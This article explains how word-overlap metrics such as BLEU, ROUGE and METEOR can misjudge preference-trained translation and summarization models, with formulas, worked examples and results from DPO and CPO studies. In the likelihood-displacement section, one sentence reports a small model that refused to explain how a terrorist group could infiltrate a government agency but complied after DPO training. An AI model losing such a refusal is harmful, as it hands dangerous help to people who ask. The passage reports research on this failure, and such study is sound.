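# Evaluating preference-trained language models when the reference texts are the kind of answer they were trained to avoid

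## What do BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR measure, and when does their reference come from the dispreferred data?

In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training then makes the language model more likely to give answers like the better one. For translation and summarization, the easiest way to check whether the model improved is with an automatic metric, which scores the model's output by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same input (the reference). BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are among the oldest such metrics still in use.

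BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR date from 2002 to 2005, when machine output was usually worse than human writing, so similarity to a human text was a reasonable measure of quality. That assumption is less reliable for preference-trained models, because the human texts in a dataset can be careless or incomplete, and some preference datasets include them as candidates that may lose to a model's answer. When they lose, training moves the model away from similar texts, which may lower its score on metrics that measure closeness to them.

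### What the formulas count

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, BLEU counts how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. The result is a precision, written pₙ: the share of what the system wrote that has a match. The count has a ceiling, known as clipping. An n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, because otherwise an output that repeated "the" seven times would have perfect single-word precision against almost any English sentence. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

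$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the output in words and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference.

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, give a pair of sentences that can illustrate how all three metrics are calculated. The output is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". All six words of the output match, as do four of its five two-word runs, two of its four three-word runs and one of its three four-word runs. The geometric mean of 6/6, 4/5, 2/4 and 1/3 is 0.60, and the brevity penalty for six words against seven is 0.85. This gives a BLEU score of 0.51, so leaving out "then"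 cuts the score by about half. An output that shares no four-word run with its reference scores zero, because one zero makes the geometric mean zero. Banerjee and Lavie point out that BLEU's designers meant it for counts pooled over an entire test set, and that its scores for single sentences can be meaningless.

ROUGE turns the division round. Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed it for summaries, where leaving out a main point is a typical fault, so the denominator is the number of n-grams in the reference. That makes ROUGE-N a recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers:

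$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \; \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g_n)}{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \; \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}(g_n)}$$

Here gₙ is an n-gram, S is one of the references, and Count_match is the number of times the n-gram occurs in both texts. For the sentence about the president, ROUGE-1 is 6/7, or 0.86, and ROUGE-2 is 4/6, or 0.67.

A variant, ROUGE-L, drops the fixed run length. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference X of m words and an output Y of n words:

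$$R = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

A larger β gives recall more weight. For the Document Understanding Conference, a large summarization evaluation, Lin set β so high that only recall counted. With β at 1, the president sentence scores 0.92. In Lin's own example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom, still scores 0.5. ROUGE-2 gives both outputs the same score, because each shares exactly one two-word sequence with the reference.

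Banerjee and Lavie built METEOR to repair specific weaknesses of BLEU in translation, above all its lack of recall. The metric first pairs up single words between output and reference, each word with at most one partner. It does this in stages: identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms. From the pairs it computes precision P and recall R and combines them in a mean that leans heavily towards recall:

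$$F_{mean} = \frac{10\,P\,R}{R + 9P}$$

Word order enters through a fragmentation penalty. METEOR groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is a stretch of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Many short chunks mean scrambled order:

$$\text{Penalty} = 0.5 \left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^3, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{mean}\,(1 - \text{Penalty})$$

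For the president sentence, P is 1 and R is 6/7, which gives a mean of 0.87. The six matched words form two chunks ("the president" and "spoke to the audience"), so the penalty is 0.02 and the METEOR score is 0.85. The BLEU score for the same sentence is 0.51. The scores differ because the one missing word breaks up several of BLEU's longer runs but hardly affects METEOR. This is a reason never to compare scores from different metrics.

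BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all assume that the human reference text is good. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) describes automatic evaluation as depending on both a metric and a reference, either of which can spoil the result. Early tests of the metrics could not always separate the two effects. Lin tested ROUGE by correlating each system's average score with scores from human judges, who had assessed how much of the content of a single manual summary each machine summary covered. Because the judges' scores also treated the manual summary's content as correct, a poor reference would have distorted them along with the ROUGE scores.

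### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same input, one preferred and one dispreferred, which many papers call "chosen" and "rejected". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons at OpenAI, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores a summary of a given post, with higher scores for the summaries that people preferred. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to increase this score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this stage. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

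Behind the reward model stands an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden quality r, and the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best possible model under "reward minus penalty for drift" has an exact formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives β times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the answer under the trained model over its probability under the frozen one, plus a term that depends on the input alone. Both answers in a pair have the same input, so the extra term cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss, a quantity that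 training makes as small as possible, that one can compute directly from the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the input, such as a post to summarize |
| y_w, y_l | the preferred and the dispreferred answer (w for "win", l for "lose") |
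| 𝒟, 𝔼 | the set of preference pairs, and the average over it |
| π_θ(y∣x) | the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for input x; θ stands for its adjustable weights |
| π_ref(y∣x) | the same probability under the starting model, a frozen copy that training does not change |
| h(y) | the logarithm of the first of these two probabilities divided by the second; it is positive when training has made answer y more likely |
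| β | a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the starting model (unrelated to the β in ROUGE-L) |
| σ | the logistic function defined above, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

When training starts, the trained model and the starting model are usually identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is −log(0.5), about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the dispreferred one, with β at 0.1, the number inside σ rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each training step raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, and the step is larger for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

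This loss does not compare outputs with a test reference. If a human-written text is used as y_l, the dispreferred response, the loss falls as that text becomes less probable relative to the preferred response, however fluent it is.

### Two things called "reference"

The subscript in π_ref is short for "reference", and most papers on the method call the frozen copy the reference model. "Starting model" is clearer because it leaves "reference" free to mean a text. The papers seldom separate the two meanings. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) write y_ref for a human translation and, a few lines later, π_ref for a frozen model. Rafailov and colleagues train against a "reference model" and then compare the results with "reference summaries".

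"Reference-free" also has two meanings. A reference-free metric scores an output using only the input and the output, with no human text for comparison, while a reference-free training method has no starting model in its loss. The full title of *SimPO* (2024) uses "Reference-Free Reward" in the training sense. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term the same way and includes SimPO and the method of Xu and colleagues in its list of reference-free methods. A paper can therefore use a reference-free training method and evaluate with reference texts, or the reverse.

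Yuan and colleagues also explain why some researchers drop the starting model. Suppose the starting model favours the worse answer in a pair by 3 units of log-probability, training has cut that to 1, and β is 1. The trained model still favours the worse answer, but because it has gained 2 units relative to the starting model, the weight on further correction has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the starting model favoured the worse answer in about 45 percent of pairs, even when it had already been through preference training. Yuan and colleagues therefore keep the starting model only for pairs where it favours the better answer.

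Other papers use "reference" even more broadly. In *References Indeed Matter?* (2025), which is about rewriting conversational questions for a search engine, the references are the passages that a good search should find, and "reference-free" training is training without them. In *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), the references are several starting models, while multi-reference BLEU uses several human translations of one sentence. A reader who sees one of these terms in an abstract has to check whether it refers to training or scoring before drawing a conclusion.

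### How a reference can end up on the losing side

The reference can "come from the dispreferred data" in three ways, which differ in how much one can infer from a falling score.

The most literal case is the rejected reference, where the text that appears as y_l in a training pair is also the reference in the test. Training has then pushed the model away from the text that the metric rewards it for matching. This can happen only if test items are also in the training data, which careful researchers avoid for other reasons, so published examples are rare. The data of Xu and colleagues come close. For each sentence in FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations, the human translation was one of three candidates, and it became the dispreferred answer whenever it scored lowest. They trained on both the development and test portions of FLORES-200 but tested on data from the WMT translation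 competitions. But FLORES-200 is a common benchmark, and anyone who computes BLEU for the resulting model on it will be scoring some outputs against translations that the model was trained to avoid.

More often, the test reference only shares a source with some of the rejected answers, such as the same writers, forum or dataset. In the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues, the references are the "TL;DR" summaries that posters wrote for their own posts, and the team also used these summaries as candidates in the comparisons. About 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons in the data for their final reward models include a poster's own summary. They also shifted the reward scale so that the average reference summary scores zero, so a positive reward means the model rates a summary as better than a typical human one. Rafailov and colleagues trained on this project's preferences and then measured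 their models against the posters' summaries in the test set. Those summaries belong to posts outside the training data, but the same kind of people wrote them for the same purpose.

A shared source is only limited evidence that the references resemble rejected answers, because answers from that source may also often be preferred. Labelers preferred the posters' summaries to those of a large model without preference training 57 percent of the time, but to those of a preference-trained model a tenth of that size only 39 percent of the time. Most of the training comparisons that involve a poster's summary pair it with one from a model without preference training, and the published breakdown doesn't include which summary won. It would therefore be wrong to call the TL;DR lines "the rejected answers" without counting how often they lost. Test references can also come from the preferred data.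 For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues compared model outputs with the preferred response in each test pair.

The last kind is the outranked reference, which no one has labelled but which people would rank below the model's output if asked. For example, the standard references for CNN and Daily Mail articles are the "highlights" that the news sites printed with them, but Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to these highlights. The Reddit training did not use the highlights. Because such a reference does not appear in the preference data, identifying one requires new human judgements of the reference itself.

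The published evidence mostly covers same-source and outranked references, and a reference can be both. In the Reddit test set, a poster's summary has the same source as dispreferred texts in the training data, and it is also outranked whenever people prefer the trained model's summary.

### Measuring whether a metric agrees with people

Whether a metric still works in these conditions is an empirical matter, and researchers settle it by correlating the metric's scores with human scores. Two of the usual measures look only at rankings. Kendall's tau (τ) goes through every possible pair of items, subtracts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the pairs on which they agree, and divides by the total. Spearman's rho (ρ) uses the distance d between an item's places in the two rankings. With n items and no ties:

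$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Both range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pearson's r has the same range, but it measures how close the scores themselves come to lying on a straight line.

The definition of an item matters a lot. For example, four translation systems might each translate the same two sentences. System A is the preference-trained version of system B, while C and D are older and weaker. People rate each translation from 1 to 5, and a metric scores it from 0 to 100.

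| System | People: sentence 1 | People: sentence 2 | People: mean | Metric: sentence 1 | Metric: sentence 2 | Metric: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 34 | 38 | 36 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 36 | 42 | 39 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 26 | 32 | 29 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 15 | 21 | 18 |

System-level correlation compares the systems' mean scores. People rank the systems A, B, C, D and the metric ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and ρ is 0.80. Segment-level correlation compares scores for single outputs. Within each system, people rate the first translation higher and the metric rates the second higher, so the segment-level correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, even though the system-level correlation is fairly high.

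Real results show a similar but smaller gap. On translations from Chinese by seven systems, Banerjee and Lavie report a system-level Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.964 for METEOR and 0.817 for BLEU. METEOR's correlation over individual translations, calculated for each system and then averaged across systems, was only 0.331. Without further detail, the claim that a metric "correlates with human judgement" could refer to either kind of correlation.

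In the invented table, the metric misorders only A and B, the trained model and its starting model, which is the comparison a developer cares about. A high system-level correlation does not rule out this error. Freitag and colleagues studied 22 English–German systems from the 2019 WMT competition and found a ρ of 0.88 and a τ of 0.72 for BLEU with the ordinary references. They caution that such values are easy to reach when the systems differ widely in quality, because any metric that can tell the best from the worst gets most pairs right. Twenty-two systems make 231 pairs, and a τ of 0.72 leaves about 32 of them in the wrong order. A metric that reversed only the top two systems would still reach a τ of 0.99.

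## Why can a better answer score lower than a worse one?

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR give their highest scores to a copy of the reference. Most departures from the reference lower the score, including those that correct its faults. A translation that includes a detail the human translator left out can lose points for the extra words. If preference training teaches a model to include such details, its score can fall across a whole test set.

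### A sentence about Haiti

Xu and colleagues use a sentence from FLORES-200 to argue that machine translations can be better than human references. The input is a Chinese sentence about Michel Martelly, who became president of Haiti in 2011. The reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which never explains the abbreviation. ALMA-13B-LoRA, which Xu and colleagues later trained with preferences, and OpenAI's GPT-4 both translated the Chinese. Their outputs are about twice as long as the reference. Both give the full name, Provisional Electoral Council, followed by the abbreviation in brackets, and both include the idea of Martelly being "selected", which is in the Chinese but not in the reference. GPT-4 also keeps the word "Haiti's" from the Chinese. ALMA drops it and makes a small mistake by having Martelly selected by the council instead of for it.

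The F1 score for single words, a simple measure of overlap, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Without punctuation, the reference has eight words. ALMA's output has 16 and shares seven of them, so its F1 is 14/24, or 0.58. GPT-4's output has 18 words and shares only six, because it has "Martelly" instead of "Martelly's", so its F1 is 12/26, or 0.46. An invented mistranslation, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in five years", has one wrong number but otherwise matches the reference, so its F1 is 14/16, or 0.875.

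| Translation | Words | Shared words | F1 | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 16 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Invented mistranslation | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The three outputs are in order from best to worst as translations of the Chinese, but their F1 and BLEU scores rise in that order. Length accounts for most of this reversal. Nine of ALMA's words have no match in the reference, including three in the council's name. ROUGE-1 measures recall, so extra words don't lower it, but it still gives ALMA's output and the mistranslation the same score. Of the words in the reference, ALMA's output lacks only "it" and the mistranslation lacks only "four", and ROUGE-1 gives the two words equal weight.

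FLORES-200 extends an earlier collection whose sentences all began as English text from Wikimedia sites, as Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. The English "reference" in this example is therefore the original and the Chinese "source" is a translation of it, which Xu and colleagues don't mention. The compilers usually took three to five consecutive sentences from an article, so an earlier sentence may well have explained the abbreviation.

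The original also seems to be right about Haiti. CEPR's *A Look at the New Provisional Electoral Council*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, describes one council as the fourth since Martelly became president. "Martelly's fifth CEP" would then be the fifth council formed during his presidency, and the Chinese translator apparently misread it as his fifth selection for the council. Both systems translated the misreading, so their outputs are better than the reference only as translations of the Chinese, which is the task being tested. A metric that uses only the Chinese and the output would treat the misreading as correct.

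### Quality on a line

A deliberately simple model shows when this kind of reversal happens. Suppose that quality is a position on a line, with better answers further to the right. A model's answers sit at m, the reference sits at r, and the score is minus the distance between them:

$$s(m) = -\,|m - r|$$

Training then improves the model by a step d, which is greater than zero. The score rises only if the new distance is smaller than the old one. Squaring both distances and simplifying gives the condition:

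$$(m + d - r)^2 < (m - r)^2 \iff m + \frac{d}{2} < r$$

The midpoint of the step has to lie below the reference. With the reference at 60, four equally genuine improvements have different effects on the score:

| Quality before | Quality after | Score before | Score after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | −20 | −10 | rises |
| 55 | 63 | −5 | −3 | rises |
| 55 | 75 | −5 | −15 | falls |
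| 70 | 80 | −10 | −20 | falls |

While a model is well below its reference in quality, its score rises as it improves. An improvement that takes the model past the reference can raise or lower the score, and every further improvement lowers it. Similarly, the metric ranks two systems correctly when the point halfway between them in quality is below the reference.

When the metrics were new, nearly all machine output was worse than the reference, but some of it no longer is. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the best system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs for which trained annotators marked errors in the 2024 WMT competition.

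Real answers also differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as wording, which a second axis can represent. Suppose a model improves from 20 points below the reference to 10 points below, while its wording moves from 0 to 20 points away. The straight-line distance grows from 20 to about 22.4, so the score falls even though the model is still below the reference in quality. This can happen with a flawless reference too, because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it is only one of many valid answers. The quality line alone therefore understates how early a model's score can start to fall as its answers improve.

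### What preference training adds

Any improvement in a model can carry it past a reference. Preference training adds a push of its own, and its direction depends on which texts won and lost in the training pairs. The gradient of the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derive, makes this visible. In the notation used above for the loss, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta h(y_l) - \beta h(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

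The symbol ∇ with the subscript θ means the direction in which changing the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred answer. The factor σ makes steps larger for pairs in the wrong order.

The formula includes only the two answers in the pair, whereas a test reference is usually a different text from the same source. Training on the pair can still change the probability of that text because all answers depend on the same weights. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, but hardly affected unrelated answers. If the effect on the dispreferred answer spreads in the same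 way, texts that resemble it will also become less likely.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out where this leads if training runs to the exact minimum of the loss:

$$\pi_{DPO}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_w(y∣x) is the probability that answer y appears as the preferred answer to x, π_l(y∣x) is the probability that it appears as the dispreferred one, and ∝ means "equal apart from a scaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1". An answer that is equally common on both sides keeps its weight from the starting model. One that is twice as common on the dispreferred side has a ratio π_w/π_l of 1/2, which at β = 0.1 becomes (1/2)¹⁰, a reduction by a factor of about 1,000. The size of this factor means little, because the derivation treats the two answers in a pair as independent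 draws and real training stops far short of the minimum. The direction of the change is more informative, and it depends on whether a kind of text is dispreferred more often than it is preferred.

A model's expected score on an input is the average similarity of its possible answers to the reference, weighted by the probability of each answer. Suppose a summarizer writes in the style of the Reddit posters 60 percent of the time, with an average ROUGE of 0.40 against the posters' summaries, and in a fuller style the rest of the time, with an average of 0.25. Its expected score is 0.34. If preference training cuts the posters' style to 30 percent, the expected score falls to 0.295, regardless of which style is better. The effect is small when the model rarely wrote like the dispreferred texts before preference training, because training has little probability to remove.

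The drop in overlap and the gain in quality can also come from different parts of the data. Pan and colleagues found that DPO's results depended mainly on the quality of the preferred answers. When they held those fixed and varied the quality of the dispreferred answers, performance hardly changed. This suggests that a developer could change the source of the dispreferred answers and shift the overlap with the references a good deal, with little effect on the model's quality. The finding may not hold for every task, since Xu and colleagues got worse translation models when they replaced natural dispreferred translations with artificially scrambled ones.

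### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

Preference training with DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers as well as dispreferred ones, so even a reference text from the preferred side may not be safe to use. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two probabilities, and that gap can widen while both fall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this likelihood displacement.

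*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. It plots the loss for a starting model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for all other answers. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability to 0.8 while leaving the other at 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.66. Halving the preferred answer's probability to 0.2 and cutting the dispreferred one's to 0.001 instead lowers the loss to 0.52. In the second case, about 0.8 of the probability has gone to answers outside the pair. No one has compared those answers with anything, so the loss doesn't measure whether they are good.

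Measurements during training show the same pattern. *ACPO* (2026) tracks βh(y) for both answers during DPO training of a model that handles images and text. The preferred answer's value rose briefly, then fell markedly after step 1,000, and the dispreferred answer's value fell too. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. The lost probability can shift to harmful answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* describes a case from Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, initially refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency but complied after DPO training.

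One suspected cause is similarity between the two answers in a pair, which is common in translation. Two good translations of a sentence may differ by only a few words, so training that makes one less likely also lowers the probability of most of the other. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) call this over-rejection in *X-ALMA*. Haoran Xu also led the earlier work on CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), a variant of DPO that drops the starting model from the loss and adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

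In the X-ALMA experiments, the team used human references as the preferred translations and the model's own translations as the dispreferred ones. For widely used languages, they added pairs in which GPT-4o's revision of the model's translation was preferred. They compared training methods on six languages, including Finnish, Georgian and Chinese. The table gives averages for translation from English. COMET-22 is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the source, the output and a reference. XCOMET-XL is a related network that the team ran without references.

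| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| Then DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 |
| Then CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 |
| Then ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 |

CPO lowered BLEU by more than four points but barely changed the learned metrics. BLEU fell even though most of the training texts similar to the references were labelled as preferred. Translation into English showed the same pattern, with BLEU falling from 32.1 to 26.5. Xu and colleagues interpret the CPO outputs as mostly accurate translations in a wider range of styles, with a few errors hidden among the harmless changes. GPT-4o's wording might explain part of the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it, because ARPO (Adaptive Rejection Preference Optimization) raised all three scores on the same data. ARPO is CPO with a weaker push against the dispreferred answer whenever the model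 finds the two answers about equally likely, so the model could have improved without CPO's loss of overlap with the references.

DPO without any additional term ruined the model. Its BLEU score was 0.7, which means hardly any of its output matched the references, and its scores on the learned metrics collapsed too. A developer who had decided in advance that a falling BLEU score meant the model had surpassed the references would have mistaken this for success. BLEU fell under both CPO and DPO, so the direction of the change alone can't distinguish the two results.

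### Scores that rise without improvement

The same arithmetic can raise a model's score as the model gets worse. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage before preference training, adjusts a model to make human-written texts as likely as possible. Its loss is −log π_θ(y∣x), where y is the human text, so the loss falls whenever the model comes closer to that text, however good or bad the text is. Xu and colleagues argue that this caps a model's quality at the level of its training data. On the line, fine-tuning moves a model towards r from either side. If it moves a model from 80 to 62, the model becomes much worse, but its score against a reference at 60 rises from −20 to −2.

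Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without changing the quality of its answers. If the fine-tuning texts and the test references come from the same source, the model picks up habits that make its output resemble the references. For example, a summarizer that learns to stop after one sentence, or to leave abbreviations unexplained, will match more of the words in references that do the same.

This can distort a before-and-after comparison, because the "before" model has usually just been through fine-tuning of this kind. ALMA-13B-LoRA had been trained on human translations, including part of FLORES-200. The fine-tuned X-ALMA model had been trained on the development portion of FLORES-200, and the X-ALMA evaluations used the test portion. Some of the fall in overlap after preference training may therefore be the loss of an advantage the starting model got from training on text from the same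 source as the references, though it is hard to say how much. When the X-ALMA team tested adding the FLORES-200 development data to the fine-tuning set, they found no significant gain, so the advantage was probably small in that case.

References can also be close to a system's output because of how people made them. Goyal and colleagues forbade their professional translators to use online translation engines, but copying from those engines was still the most significant problem their automatic checks found. They rejected suspected copies because a reference taken from an engine would unfairly raise that engine's score on any reference-based metric, even though the engine hadn't changed.

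### How much the reference matters in practice

The evidence is mixed on how large this effect is. *In the Blind* (2026), which builds substitute references from machine translations, reviews the evidence that reference quality limits evaluation quality and calls it inconclusive. Mathur and colleagues found in 2020 that metrics agreed with human judges about equally well whether the references were better or worse, but Freitag and colleagues found in 2023 that poor human references can make metrics much less reliable.

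On this line, the two results could both be true if nearly all the systems in a study sit well below even the worse set of references. Moving r would then change every score but almost no rankings. For example, references at 60 and 80 produce the same order for systems at 20, 30 and 40. If the systems are at 55, 65 and 75, a reference at 80 still preserves their order, but a reference at 60 reverses the upper two. On this account, a weak reference does little harm when the systems are weak and mostly affects the ranking of the strongest ones, which are likely to include a preference-trained model and its starting model.

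## What happened to the scores when models were trained on preferences?

In the two best-documented runs, CPO for translation and OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit summaries, word-overlap scores fell after preference training while people rated the outputs higher. The details of the CPO run don't fit well with the explanation that overlap fell because training taught the models to avoid human-written texts. BLEU also barely changed in a third run, which used many human translations as rejected examples.

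### How CPO chose its training pairs

Xu and colleagues took all 2,009 sentences in the development and test portions of FLORES-200. They paired English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian in both directions, which gave about 20,000 sentences to translate. Each had three candidate translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they were about to train. They scored all three with two reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, both neural networks with about ten billion parameters. They used the candidate with the highest average score as the preferred translation and the one with the lowest as the dispreferred translation, and discarded the third. They added a small set of pairs that people had judged, which made little difference to the results.

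The same two metrics show how the human references compared with the machine translations. "Beats reference" is the share of sentences on which a system's translation outscored the human reference.

| Translation | KIWI-XXL | Beats reference | XCOMET | Beats reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English: reference | 85.31 | – | 88.82 | – |
| Into English: ALMA-13B-LoRA | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
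| Into English: GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| Out of English: reference | 87.85 | – | 94.42 | – |
| Out of English: ALMA-13B-LoRA | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| Out of English: GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

The references scored badly for translation into English and fairly well for translation out of it. This may be partly because the English texts in FLORES-200 are the originals, as in the sentence about Haiti. When a metric scores the English "reference" against a Chinese or Czech source, anything the translator changed lowers the original's score.

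Xu and colleagues also break down the preference data by origin, but they do not specify whether the shares are of the preferred or the dispreferred translations. Human references account for between 17 percent (German) and 27 percent (Czech). These are more likely shares of the preferred translations, because GPT-4 has the largest average share, 39 percent. It also had the highest scores from both metrics when averaged over the two directions, so it probably did not come last most often.

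The win ratios also support this reading. According to KIWI-XXL, ALMA beat the reference on 73 percent of sentences into English and GPT-4 beat it on 79 percent, so the reference came last on at least 53 percent. Even if it never came last out of English, it would have come last on at least 26 percent over both directions, more than its average share of 23 percent in the breakdown. This is not proof, because XCOMET's win ratios allow a much lower minimum and the team averaged the two metrics. But a reader who takes "17 to 27 percent" as the share of rejected texts that people wrote is probably reading the breakdown backwards.

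### The CPO loss

CPO's loss has two parts. In the notation used above for DPO, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the DPO loss with a starting model, π_ref, that gives every answer the same probability. The two π_ref terms then cancel, so training no longer requires storing and running a second model. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred translation. It penalizes the model for making that translation less likely, which the first part alone would allow.

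Xu and colleagues support the first part with a proof, but it has a gap. They assume a starting model that matches the preferred data perfectly, and argue that the DPO loss for that model, plus a constant, can never exceed the simpler loss. Such a model gives the preferred translation a probability of 1, which leaves 0 for the dispreferred one. The DPO loss is then infinite and the constant, which contains the logarithm of that 0, is minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. No real model matches the preferred data perfectly either, so the case for CPO rests mainly on its results.

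Training changed only 12 million added weights, about 0.1 percent of the model's size, in a single pass over the data. The main tests used WMT data from 2021 for Icelandic and from 2022 for the other languages. The test references therefore had only their type of source in common with the rejected human texts.

### Scores before and after

Xu and colleagues compared CPO with plain DPO and with fine-tuning on the preferred translations alone, using the same model and data for each. The averages below cover five languages in each direction.

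| Model | BLEU | COMET-22 | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Out of English** | | | | |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 31.87 | 87.00 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred | 30.90 | 87.07 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 30.87 | 86.77 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| CPO | 27.03 | 87.74 | 85.74 | 94.05 |
| **Into English** | | | | |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 35.82 | 84.59 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred | 36.53 | 85.01 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
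| DPO | 35.28 | 84.55 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 35.45 | 85.21 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

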